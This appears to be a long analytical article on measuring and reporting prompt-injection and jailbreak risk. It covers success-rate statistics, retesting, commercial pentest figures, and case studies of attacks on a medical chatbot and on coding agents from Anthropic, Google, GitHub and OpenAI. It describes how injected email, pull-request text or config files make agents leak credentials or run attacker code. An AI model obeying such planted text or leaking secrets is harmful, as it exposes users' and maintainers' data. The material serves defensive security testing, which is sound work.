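| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

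The simple formula is fairly close for 10 or 15 attempts and badly wrong for 100. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with one that gives each harmful request its own chance of success, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β). For a large number of attempts *N*, the success rate is approximately 1 − *C* × *N*^(−α), where *C* depends on α and β. If α is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of requests that have never succeeded. Under the simple formula, that share would shrink to almost nothing.

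Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate for 1,000 with an average error of under two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. Few engagements have room for 100 attempts on each of many requests. Rankings can also change with the number of tries, which testers can take into account without running that many attempts. One attack was less successful than another on GPT-4.1-mini at the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A tester who drops the weaker wordings after a single round may be dropping the ones that would work best for a persistent attacker.

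The average also hid large differences in success rate between CAISI's five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. A client needs a separate rate for each harm, which is another advantage of choosing just one at the start.

### What a clean retest proves

Suppose the client installs a filter, and all 60 entries now fail. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 5% would still produce 60 failures in a row about once in 22 retests. At the usual 95% confidence level, the retest therefore rules out only success rates above about 5%. When every attempt fails, dividing three by the number of failed attempts gives a quick estimate of this limit.

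| Attempts, all failed | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of at least one success in 20 more tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 95% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |

Even if all 60 attacks in a retest fail, an attacker who sends 20 emails could therefore still have a better than even chance of at least one succeeding. Spikee's entries come in related groups, so 60 failures rule out less than the table implies.

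Spikee can copy the successful attacks into a new test set. Replaying only those saves time, but it makes any fix look effective. If each of 60 emails worked 30% of the time, about 18 would succeed in the first test. If those 18 were replayed on the unrepaired application, only about five would succeed again. The tester should rerun the whole set and then send the most reliable email many more times.

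When the full set is too large, a tester can run a sample. By default, Spikee picks the same sample every time, which Reversec Labs' *Spikee* describes as useful for regression testing. The model's answers to the same inputs can still vary.

Both tests must also allow the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for an older one. The older method got one answer per harmful request, while the new one got 392 and needed only one of them to work. If each try has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 392 works is about 98%. A client could make a similar mistake by comparing a first test that allowed ten attempts per email with a retest that allowed one, since the success rate could fall even if the system hadn't changed.

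Testers don't need to do this counting for fixes outside the model. For example, if the client stops the webmail page from loading external images, the tester can insert an image link into a summary by hand and check whether the browser requests the image.

### Are reproducible exploits impossible?

The claim in SC Media that standard methods cannot produce reproducible exploits against AI models is true only if "reproducible" means "certain to work next time".

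A success rate can also be reproducible enough for a report, because another tester can confirm or refute it by sending the same email 20 times. If one tester reports 14 successes in 20 attempts and a colleague using the same email and application gets 13, the colleague has confirmed the finding. If the colleague gets two, something about the test must have changed, because the Wilson interval for the second result, 3% to 30%, doesn't overlap with the interval for the first.

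Changes to the system being tested are a bigger obstacle to reproducing a finding than random variation in its responses. If the supplier has withdrawn the model, no number of attempts will reproduce the finding. For example, when Quarkslab wrote up a real engagement in which it had used Spikee, the original model was no longer available. A careful record still lets the next tester see what has changed.

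### What to record for a rerun

Spikee's printed summary of the webmail test includes counts for each type and delimiter, but not the model version or temperature, which a tester should record separately. The test's date, 23 January 2025, is known only from the timestamp at the end of the results file's name.

| Item | For the webmail summariser |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and the company hosting it |
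| Settings | Temperature, reasoning mode and maximum length of the answer |
| Prompts | The application's own instructions, and every hostile email in full |
| Tools | What the application can do, its filters, and whether its page loads outside images |
| Data | The other emails in the mailbox, including the one with the reset code |
| Date | When each run started and finished |
| Attempts | Every attempt, including failures and errors, and the rule for stopping |
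| Success check | The marker string, or the judging model with its version, prompt and temperature |

The prompts can matter as much as the model. In Reversec's benchmark of models from 2024, GPT-4o mini, always at temperature 0, followed 74% of the injections when it had no system message, 83% when it had one, and 40% when it had a system message and markers around the untrusted text.

The harness, the software that gives a model its tools and permissions, can also change the result. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while the earlier table shows how often it failed when operating a graphical interface. A report that names only "Claude Opus 4.6" doesn't identify which setup was tested.

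The measured success rate can change with the success check, even if the application stays the same. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a check that looked for refusal phrases gave a success rate of 100% when each harmful request got 100 attempts. When the author read the answers, the rate was about 42%, by an admittedly informal standard. Models used as judges can also make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A fix that changes the style of the summaries could similarly shift a judge's errors and look like an improvement.

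Testers need to log each attempt as well as the totals. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their critique because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyse. A line for each attempt lets a later tester recalculate the rate under a different check, or separate real failures from requests that timed out. Spikee's stopping rule needs particular care because the tool can retry a prompt until it gets a successful response, and its adaptive attacks start only after the original entry has failed. A run with these options on will produce a higher ASR than the plain run that gave 31.67%.

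### When one model's output is another model's input

The webmail summariser calls a model once, but many applications call models several times in a row, and a list of ready-made attacks can miss serious weaknesses in them. Capitella built a workout planner to demonstrate this in *Multi-Chain Prompt Injection Attacks*. One call rewrites the user's request, a second decides which part of the application should handle it, a third produces a plan as structured data, and a fourth turns the plan into a readable summary.

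When Capitella sent a familiar kind of jailbreak, the first call followed it and produced the forbidden text. The next stage expected data in a fixed format, couldn't parse the text, and stopped with an error, so from outside the attack appeared to have failed. In another attempt, the rewriting step dropped most of the attack and turned the rest into a harmless fitness question, which the application rejected as unsupported.

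A fixed list of prompts does badly here because its prompts suit a single exchange with a chatbot. The attack that worked against the planner carried a separate instruction for each stage and kept the data in the format the next stage needed. It controlled the final summary, and one version leaked the user's profile through an image link. The attacker's text travelled in an extra field that the planner accepted, although a plan was supposed to contain only numbers. The developers of such an application might have expected this structure to protect them.

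The success check fails in these applications too, if it covers only the final answer. If an injection has a 50% chance of getting through each of four stages, it reaches the end about 6% of the time. A tester who sees only the final answer will record that low rate without learning that the injection gets through each stage half the time. With logs from the client, the tester can look for the marker after every call. In the May 2026 talk *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once*, Capitella likewise recommends following inputs and outputs through the whole chain, including intermediate results that the application reuses. Errors are also worth checking, because an error that appears only with hostile input may be a partial success.

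The extra field also allows a more repeatable test. The developers can make the planner reject any data with unexpected fields, and a tester can check that rule by submitting data with an extra field directly to the planner, without going through a model.

### Why a low rate does not mean a secure application

A low ASR can be misleading because some successes were hidden or, more commonly, because the tester used the wrong attacks. In the same AgentDojo work, CAISI found that the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the user's tasks and measuring them on others. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the team had not used to develop them.

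Both measurements used the same agent, so a tester who stopped at 11% would have had an accurate figure for the old attacks but a very misleading impression of the agent. Going from one attempt to 25 raised CAISI's average by 23 points, while changing the attack raised the rate by 70 points. The two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a tester with a spare day should probably adapt the attack before repeating the old list.

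A low success rate also doesn't rule out that someone else will find an attack that works. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest where more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones too, while the reverse was less common. This is a good reason to start a short engagement with attacks that have already worked on a robust model.

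Capitella says that a low ASR from Spikee doesn't make an application secure, and that testers should assume a well-resourced attacker will get through. He recommends monitoring for repeated attempts and suspending the users who make them. This suits direct injection, where the attacker has an account to suspend. A stranger who emails the webmail user has no account on the application and can change the sender's address between messages. Suspending the recipient would punish the victim. For the summariser, blocking outside images is the better recommendation, and the tester can verify it in a few minutes.

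## Records of commercial penetration tests

Testing firms see far more client applications than researchers do, and some publish pooled statistics. These statistics cover real products rather than imitations like those in AgentDojo and the webmail demonstration, but each firm decides what to count and publish.

### What Cobalt's percentages are shares of

Cobalt sells penetration tests through an online platform. Its *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Cobalt removed the clients' details from the test records and gave the records to the Cyentia Institute (2026), an outside research firm, for analysis. A separate survey of 450 security leaders and practitioners covered their own organisations. Cobalt's companion report on AI, the *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026), gives the number surveyed as 455.

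The table compares the main figures with the previous year's, which come from Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) and Cobalt's *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025).

| Figure | What it covers | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk rate, AI tests | All findings from tests of AI and LLM applications | 32% | 32% |
| High-risk rate, all tests | All findings from every kind of test | 13% | 12% |
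| Resolution rate, AI tests | High-risk findings only | 21% | 38.4% |
| Resolution rate, all tests | Findings of any severity | 48% | 52% |
| Time to fix, AI tests | High-risk findings that somebody fixed | 19 days | 36 days |

Testers rated about one in three AI findings as high risk, compared with about one in eight findings overall. Cobalt says the ratio between these rates has held at 2.7 for two years, but the 2025 figures give about 2.5. The 2025 edition covered ten years of tests, so even this small change may come from leaving out the older tests.

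Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) and Cobalt both report that two in three serious AI findings stay open. But a resolution rate of 38.4% leaves 61.6% open, which is closer to three in five.

That is still the lowest rate of any test type. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) gives a rate of 77.3% for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. The 52% for all tests is a poor comparison because it includes minor findings, which clients fix less often. The 2025 edition allows a fairer comparison, as it reports that clients resolved 69% of serious findings overall and 21% of those from AI tests.

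Some of the gap may come from the age of the findings. Cobalt began testing LLM applications only in 2022, so its AI findings are probably newer on average than the rest, and clients would have had less time to fix them. Cobalt's half-life measure allows for this. It is the number of days until clients have fixed half of a set of findings, with those still open counted in the set. It ranges from 10 days for the best tenth of organisations to 249 for the worst. A half-life for AI findings alone would be more informative than the 38.4%.

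For prompt injection, the rate also depends on how carefully someone retested, because one failed replay doesn't show that a fix worked.

### Slower repairs, or harder ones

Cobalt interprets the rise from 19 to 36 days as progress. In its account, teams fixed only the easy flaws in 2025 and have now started on those that need changes to the application's design or help from a supplier. (The 2025 report calls the 19 days a mean, while Cobalt now describes both figures as medians.)

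The median repair time can rise when clients fix more findings, even if nobody has become slower. Suppose clients had fixed 21 findings out of 100. The median would be the time taken by the eleventh fastest repair. If they then fixed 17 more, all of them slowly, the median would move to between the nineteenth and twentieth. But a team that finally cleared a backlog of easy findings would raise the median in the same way, so a long repair time doesn't necessarily mean that the repair was difficult.

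The 36-day median for AI findings is close to the 39 days that the median organisation takes to resolve its high-risk findings of all kinds, according to Cobalt's *Top 15 Statistics from the 2026 State of Pentesting Report* (2026). The first figure is a median across findings and the second a median across organisations, so they are not strictly comparable, but they don't support Help Net Security's statement that AI flaws get fixed more slowly than anything else. The AI findings that clients fix take about as long as other findings, but more AI findings remain unfixed.

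### Three explanations for the open findings

Cobalt gives three reasons for the low resolution rate. Too few people understand both security and AI, some flaws lie in a model that only its vendor can change, and most AI projects are too new to have mature security processes. None of the published rates separates the effects of these causes, although some of the figures are relevant to them.

The share of survey respondents who felt equipped to deal with AI threats fell from 64% to 51%, even though the resolution rate nearly doubled in the same year. Confidence is a poor measure of expertise, though, and people may feel less equipped because they have learned more about the problem.

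Cobalt comes closest to testing the explanation about processes. Organisations that test continuously resolved 45% of critical findings within three days, compared with 10% for those that test mainly for compliance. However, these figures aren't limited to findings in LLM applications, and organisations that test continuously may differ in other ways. Continuous testing of LLM applications also became slightly less common over the year, so it is unlikely to explain why more of their flaws were fixed.

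Gunter Ollman, Cobalt's chief technology officer, attributes the poor resolution rate largely to flaws in the models themselves in Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. A client can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can limit the model's access to the data it needs. This was part of the remedy in the 2025 report when testers made a fraud detection system reveal personal data. Whether such a finding counts as resolved depends on whether "resolved" means that the model no longer follows the injection or that following it no longer does any harm.

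Other security companies offered their own explanations in CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026). Adrian Furtuna of Pentest-Tools.com says developers know how to fix SQL injection but have no established procedure for prompt injection. Benny Lakunishok of Zero Networks blames divided responsibility, since an AI project may involve engineering, legal and procurement teams. Cobalt also acknowledged in 2025 that many companies accept the risk to launch sooner, in which case they leave some findings open by choice.

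Cobalt could test the vendor explanation by comparing how often clients fix SQL injection in AI applications and in other applications. If vendors are the obstacle, the two rates should be similar, and mainly prompt injection should remain unfixed. If clients fix SQL injection less often in AI applications, the problem is how they run AI projects.

### Ordinary web flaws among the AI findings

In Cobalt's 2024 AI and LLM tests, the most common finding was SQL injection, at 19.4%. Insecure output handling, in which an application trusts the model's text without checking it, accounted for 14.5%, and prompt injection for 11.5%. Another 9.7% was stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script on a website and it runs in other visitors' browsers. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting, which testers have reported in web applications for decades, together made up 29.1% of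 the findings.

In the 2026 data, prompt injection accounts for 37.6%. Testers may have looked harder for it, or clients may have built more applications vulnerable to it. Cobalt may also have changed what it counts. Prompt injection already made up 30% of the LLM-specific findings listed for 2024, so leaving out ordinary web flaws would produce most of the increase. But the 2026 categories that Cobalt lists add up to less than 60%, so the remainder could still include web flaws.

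Prompt injection doesn't explain why AI applications have so many high-risk findings. Testers rated 34.4% of prompt injections high risk, barely above the 32% for all AI findings. If both figures describe the same tests, the rate for other AI findings was about 31%. The cause must be something more general about these applications, such as the data they can reach or how quickly companies build them, or the way testers rate the findings.

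Testers rate severity using their own judgement, and they have had less practice with AI applications than with websites. To find out how much of the gap between 32% and 12% comes from these ratings, a firm would have to give the same findings to two testers and see how often they agreed.

The sample also appears to be small. The smallest total that reproduces all of Cobalt's percentages for 2026 is 402 findings, of which 151 would be prompt injection. With that total, the 37.5% high-risk rate for excessive agency would be six of 16 findings, with a Wilson interval of 18% to 61%. Cobalt then couldn't rank excessive agency above prompt injection with any confidence. The highest rate, 50% for insecure plugin design and model theft, could be based on as few as two findings.

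### What organisations blame for their incidents

Penetration testers record weaknesses, so Cobalt used its survey to ask about actual incidents. Of the respondents, 19% said their organisation had experienced an incident involving AI, 18% were unsure and 19% preferred not to answer.

| Cause | Share of organisations with an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Unapproved use of AI by staff ("shadow AI") | 44% |
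| Improper output handling | 41% |
| Data and model poisoning | 41% |
| Supply chain problems | 35% |
| Prompt injection | 34% |

Help Net Security describes the 44% as a share of incidents, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%, New Study Finds* (2026) treats it as a share of the organisations that had an incident. The second reading makes more sense because the five figures add up to 195%, so respondents must have been able to choose more than one answer.

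About 86 of the 455 respondents reported an incident, so around 38 chose unapproved AI and 29 chose prompt injection. With so few responses, each share has a margin of error of about ten points, and the ranking of causes is uncertain. The categories also overlap. Both apply if an employee connects an unapproved assistant to the company's mailbox and a stranger hijacks it by email.

Prompt injection ranks higher here than in OWASP's public incident records, where it fell outside the top ten. Respondents can report incidents that never reached a public database, which may account for some of the difference. They may also be guessing at causes that nobody investigated. All respondents work at organisations with more than 500 employees (Salivio, 2026, *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws*), so the ranking may not apply to small companies.

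### Other firms, other denominators

Kroll, a risk consultancy, reported a much higher figure for prompt injection in a September 2024 webinar. After eight months of testing LLM applications, it had found prompt injection in 92% of "assessments with LLM findings", and more than one instance in 38%. These percentages exclude assessments in which the testers found nothing wrong with the LLM. If such assessments made up half of Kroll's total, the rate of prompt injection across all of them would be 46%.

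By 2025 Kroll was completing over 100 assessments a year that included generative AI components. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) says only that testers found prompt injection "frequently", but it describes work for five clients in more detail. A retailer's refund system asked customers to upload a picture of their receipt, and text added to the picture made the system approve a refund that should have been referred to a member of staff. An online pharmacy's chatbot gave inaccurate drug information after the testers got past its filter. Testers could make a health insurance assistant produce guidance containing malicious code. For a telephone agent that could reset passwords, Kroll describes what a successful injection might expose but doesn't claim to have achieved one. The fifth client wanted advice on a chatbot still in development.

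The refund case would make a strong finding because the client can measure the loss in money. Kroll also warns that indirect injection is a particular threat to applications that read web pages and email, but none of these examples involves a third party planting text for someone else's assistant to read.

CyberCX, a testing firm in Australia and New Zealand, found at least one severe flaw in half of its 2025 tests of AI systems. One of its directors told IT Brief New Zealand that this was about double the rate for web applications. Because Cobalt's 32% is a share of findings rather than tests, the two firms' figures could describe identical applications. If each finding independently has a 32% chance of being severe, a test with two findings has a 54% chance of including at least one severe flaw. Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that CyberCX found severe flaws in 77% of its social engineering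 tests, in which testers try to deceive staff.

Testing companies also seem to differ in what they count as a finding. BreachLock, another testing company, recorded 531,770 findings in 4,970 tests, or about 107 per test (Lagonsin, 2026, *BreachLock report flags AI, cloud & web logic risks*). CyberCX recorded more than 70,000 findings in over 7,500 engagements, or about nine per engagement. BreachLock also says that every AI application it tested had vulnerabilities from the OWASP list for LLMs, which is unsurprising if its average test records 107 findings.

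### Microsoft's review of 100 products

Microsoft's AI Red Team tests the company's own products and doesn't sell tests to clients. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 80 of its operations between 2021 and October 2024. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* gives the mix of targets as 45% applications and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. About three-quarters of the targets were more than a bare model, so the review is closer to penetration testing than most laboratory work is.

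One of the eight lessons in Bullwinkel and colleagues' review is that attackers don't need gradients. Basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, which supports the work it cites by Apruzzese and colleagues. The review recommends starting with simple attacks and aiming them at the whole system, because the most effective attacks usually combine several weaknesses. Testing the model alone would have missed most of one operation, in which the testers used hand-written injections to learn which internal functions an application had. They then used an indirect injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

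The team also concluded that AI applications keep their old security flaws while acquiring new ones. Its example is a video-processing service that used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common program for handling video. An attacker could upload a file that made the server request internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

The review includes very few measurements. Bullwinkel and colleagues count operations and products, and mention generating 50 images per prompt in a test for gender bias, but they do not report success rates, the number of findings or the share that Microsoft fixed. Without these figures, readers cannot check claims that something happens "often". The case studies are also an odd selection for readers interested in prompt injection. Two are jailbreaks, one concerns a chatbot's replies to a distressed user, one is the gender bias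 test, and the last is the FFmpeg flaw. None is an indirect injection, although the team says it used the technique in a variety of operations.

### Whose applications get tested

Commercial records cover only applications that somebody paid to have tested, and in Cobalt's 2025 survey a third of organisations did not regularly test their generative AI products. Shadow AI Watch reasons that organisations without regular testing probably have more severe flaws than CyberCX's clients. That is plausible, but within a company, the applications chosen for testing could have more severe flaws than the rest. A company that can afford only one test would sensibly choose an assistant that handles invoices over one that answers questions about the canteen menu. A flaw in the invoice assistant will get a higher severity rating, so pooled rates could overstate the danger in a typical AI application.

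The mix of clients also changes from year to year. If Cobalt gained customers who fixed findings faster, its resolution rate would rise without any existing customer improving. Following the same clients through both years would show whether that happened.

The firms' commercial interest affects which figures they publish and what they conclude from them. Cobalt reports that 78% of security teams have had automated tools miss critical flaws, and that support for full automation has fallen from 29% to 9%. Cobalt, which sells testing by humans, recommends it for critical systems and all AI applications. The advice may well be good, since a fixed list of attacks does badly against an unfamiliar application. But human testers miss flaws too, and there is no comparable figure for them.

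Unapproved AI was the most common answer in Cobalt's own survey of incidents, but it is largely absent from the test records because a client can't put a tool in scope without knowing that its staff use it.

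## Case reports of single exploits

Case reports describe how a single attack worked and what happened after the testers reported it, which Cobalt's percentages don't show. Three recent ones cover a chatbot belonging to a paying client and coding agents from Anthropic, Google, GitHub and OpenAI. The vendors' responses ranged from dismissing a report to scoring a flaw 10 out of 10.

### From a chatbot to an administrator's account

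Quarkslab, a security company, attacked a customer's live system in a red team exercise. It started with a low-privilege account and found a way to take over an administrator's account. To protect the customer, Quarkslab describes the attack using a replica, a medical assistant called FailMed AI.

The testers noticed that the chatbot would repeat formatting from a user's message and that the web page displayed the reply without checking it. They first worked out that an attacker could use this to send a summary of someone's medical data to an outside server by persuading that person to submit a prepared message. They kept looking for a more serious flaw and found that the page would also run a script contained in a reply. At that point, the script ran only in the tester's own browser.

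Ordinary web flaws made the exploit dangerous. The page placed no effective limits on scripts, and a script could read the cookie that kept a user logged in. The server also let any logged-in user open anyone else's conversation if they had its address. An attacker could therefore prepare a conversation, send the link to an administrator, and take over the platform if the administrator opened it.

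The model only had to repeat some text once for this attack to work. The application saved the conversation, so the attacker could try until the model repeated the text and then send out the link. After that, the attack did not depend on the model's randomness. An injection sent to an email assistant, by contrast, has to work when the user asks for a summary. Even a 1% success rate would have been enough against Quarkslab's target, because the application did not limit requests and about 300 independent attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

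Quarkslab considers the flaws modest individually but severe in combination. If a report only rates each finding separately, a client could see a list of medium ratings and postpone all the fixes. The report also has to describe the whole chain and give it its own severity rating.

Quarkslab mainly recommended treating the model as untrusted and making every reply safe before displaying it. It also recommended a strict policy on scripts and a check on who may open a conversation. The client could make all these changes without altering the model. Quarkslab doesn't say whether the client made them or whether anyone retested afterwards.

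### Why the testers stopped at Spikee

Writing injections by hand is tedious when the answers vary, so the testers ran one of Spikee's ready-made prompt sets and checked the replies for odd behaviour. Quarkslab describes garak and PyRIT as more advanced, but did not use them because Spikee had already produced an interesting result.

Stopping at the first promising result was reasonable in a red team exercise, because the testers wanted an administrator's account and the remaining steps were in the website, where more prompts would not have helped. Testers have less reason to stop there in a penetration test meant to cover the whole application. The case can't show that Spikee is better than the other tools, because nobody ran them on the same target. Quarkslab doesn't report how many prompts it sent or how many worked.

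### A proof of concept with a substitute model

The client's original model was no longer available, so the testers used a custom model in the replica to reproduce the original findings. They built the surrounding application with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The replica shows only that an application with these flaws will expose an administrator's account if its model repeats the attacker's text. It can't show whether the client's model repeated the text, or how often, because Quarkslab chose a substitute that would. Quarkslab also built the web flaws into the replica deliberately. Readers therefore have to rely on its account of what happened on the live system, though confidentiality would have required this even if the client's model had still been available.

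The client loses less than outside readers do, because a developer can put a harmless script into a saved reply by hand and check whether the page runs it, using any model or none. If the finding had been that an injection made the model give dangerous medical advice, no one could have properly retested the original weakness after the model was replaced. The tester could only have started again with the new model.

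### Comment and Control

Quarkslab's client is anonymous, but *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) names its targets: Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. All three work with GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a code repository, such as an outsider reporting a bug or proposing a change to the code (a pull request). The agent reads what the outsider wrote while it has access to the repository's credentials.

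In each attack, Guan's text made the agent publish those credentials on GitHub, where he could read them. They included the keys that maintainers use to pay for an AI model and tokens that give access to the repository. Someone with a stolen token could do the same damage whether they obtained it through prompt injection or a conventional flaw, as The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out.

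Guan distinguishes his attack from classic indirect injection, in which the attacker waits for a user to ask about a page or document. In his attack, the job can start as soon as an outsider submits the text. This is still indirect injection by the usual definition, but it is more severe because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Copilot is a partial exception because a maintainer has to assign it the task, though the maintainer can't see the malicious instructions on the page.

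Not every repository with such an agent was exposed, because GitHub by default withholds secrets from jobs triggered by pull requests from forks. Some maintainers choose settings that release them, so a tester who finds one of these agents should check the client's settings before copying Guan's severity rating into a report.

The table combines Guan's account with the dates in Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*.

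| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Guan reports the Claude attack. Anthropic asks whether it could expose more sensitive data, and he shows that it can |
| November 2025 | Anthropic pays $100, raises its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 and updates the documentation |
| After the Claude report | Guan tries the approach on Gemini and Copilot with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Google pays $1,337 |
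| March 2026 | GitHub, which at first closed the Copilot report, pays $500 |
| 15 April 2026 | Guan publishes. None of the vendors has issued a CVE or a public advisory |

Guan himself gives the amount of Google's payment, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* repeats it, although The Next Web describes the payment as undisclosed. The payments had little to do with severity, as Anthropic paid the least of the three for a flaw it had scored as critical.

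### How GitHub came to reopen its report

None of the three vendors answered Lyons's questions, so their positions come mainly from the replies Guan quotes and from their documentation. Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its documentation, the company tells users to review only trusted pull requests and to require a maintainer's approval before the tool runs on outsiders' work. This advice is clear, but it limits a product meant to find security problems in code changes, because maintainers have the most reason to check changes from strangers.

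GitHub initially closed the Copilot report as "informative", saying that the issue was already known and posed no significant security risk, and that its staff could not reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code. GitHub had built a filter to keep credentials away from the commands the agent runs, but other processes within the agent's reach still held them. GitHub then reopened the report and paid him.

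GitHub's engineers could check the claim in the second submission by reading the code, which shows that a filter covers one process and misses another. They did not have to reproduce a demonstration in which Copilot leaks a token, which may fail on the next attempt, as GitHub apparently discovered. This is only one case, and GitHub did not say why it changed its mind, so Guan's persistence may have mattered as much as his evidence.

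GitHub's final reply still called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation". Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* places this phrase in GitHub's first response, but Guan quotes it from the resolution. Techzine also reports that GitHub published plans in March for narrower access to secrets and a firewall on outgoing traffic in Actions. Both measures would help even if the agent still followed instructions from strangers.

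### Small fixes and missing warnings

Anthropic and Google made narrower changes. According to SecurityWeek, Google added protective instructions to the system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked the one command that Guan had used to read the credentials. In his write-up, Guan argues that the agent could get the same information another way, but he told SecurityWeek that he had not attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so this is an informed prediction.

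Checking which tools and credentials the agent still has would be a better retest of Anthropic's change than replaying Guan's original text. The replayed attack would fail because one command was missing, even if the agent still obeyed the text and still had access to the keys. Guan recommends listing the few tools an agent needs and blocking everything else. A tester can verify such a list more easily than a growing list of forbidden commands.

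The missing advisories mattered because people often stay on one version of a tool. Guan told Lyons that he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version and might never find out. Without a CVE, vulnerability scanners would not have flagged it.

The Next Web says that attackers already exploit such vulnerabilities, but it names no victim of these three attacks. The absence of known victims is weak evidence of safety because, as Lyons notes, an attacker could delete the agent's message and restore an innocent title afterwards. Maintainers who later looked at the pull request would see very little. A tester who demonstrates such an attack should therefore save the logs and the original text immediately.

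### Novee and the handoffs inside the harness

At the Black Hat conference on 5 August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee presented separate attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. He had tried them on the vendors' own repositories, using the configurations the vendors ship or recommend. Novee sells AI penetration testing, so it benefits when companies worry about such flaws.

In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), Meged calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and locates the vulnerabilities in the harness around the model. In one pattern, the harness approves a command because it only reads data, and a later stage publishes the output by default. The two decisions together reveal a secret, although each looks reasonable on its own.

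The email assistant could fail in the same way. Its developer might allow it to read invoices without approval and separately have it post daily summaries to a channel that contractors can see. A tester who checks only the assistant's permissions would find nothing alarming. Meged advises teams to follow the agent's output to any other part of the system that uses it and ask whether the original approval still makes sense there.

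Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) lists three findings for Claude Code and one each for Gemini CLI and Codex. On Claude Code, an attacker could run programs, read files and steal keys. On Gemini CLI, an attacker could steal a token and potentially alter the product's main repository, putting everyone who later downloaded it at risk. Codex takes standing instructions from a file called AGENTS.md. A faulty rule failed to make this file read-only, so an attacker could change it and later stages of the job would follow the attacker's instructions.

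Anthropic patched each Claude Code finding and paid for it. Meged says the patches were competent, but that his team learned from each one where to look next. By the last round, the team could recover secrets without connecting to an outside server or leaving a log. He argues that paying for each bypass encourages a vendor to consider the matter closed while the same design remains in place.

The other vendors changed more of the surrounding system. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that Google changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, even though this could break existing workflows. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. That protects OpenAI's repository, but other companies with similar workflows have to read the documentation and make the change themselves. Mynavi News' statement that the vendors had fixed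 the flaws before the talk is therefore a little too reassuring.

### What the score of 10.0 covers

The flaw in Google's Gemini CLI has an official identifier, CVE-2026-12537. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) shows that Google assigned the number itself and published the record on 24 June. According to the description in Lutra Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), a malicious configuration file could make Gemini CLI, when run on an automated system, execute an attacker's code before its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, had started.

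In its conference announcement, Novee (2026) describes a Gemini CLI exploit with a score of 10.0 that "requires no model interaction". The exploit is not prompt injection, because the model doesn't have to read anything. Meged planned to present it at another conference, DEF CON, under the title "No Prompt Required".

Help Net Security and Underhill still attach the same score to the Black Hat work, in which Gemini CLI failed to enforce a restriction on the commands its agent could run. The confusion probably arose because Google's advisory covers both problems. The copy in Corgea's *Gemini CLI* mentions both folder trust and lists of permitted tools in its title, and puts the whole advisory under CVE-2026-12537 with a score of 10.0. The description in the CVE record covers only the configuration file. It omits the command restriction problem, which is the one people rely on when they cite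 the score as proof that a prompt injection scored 10.0.

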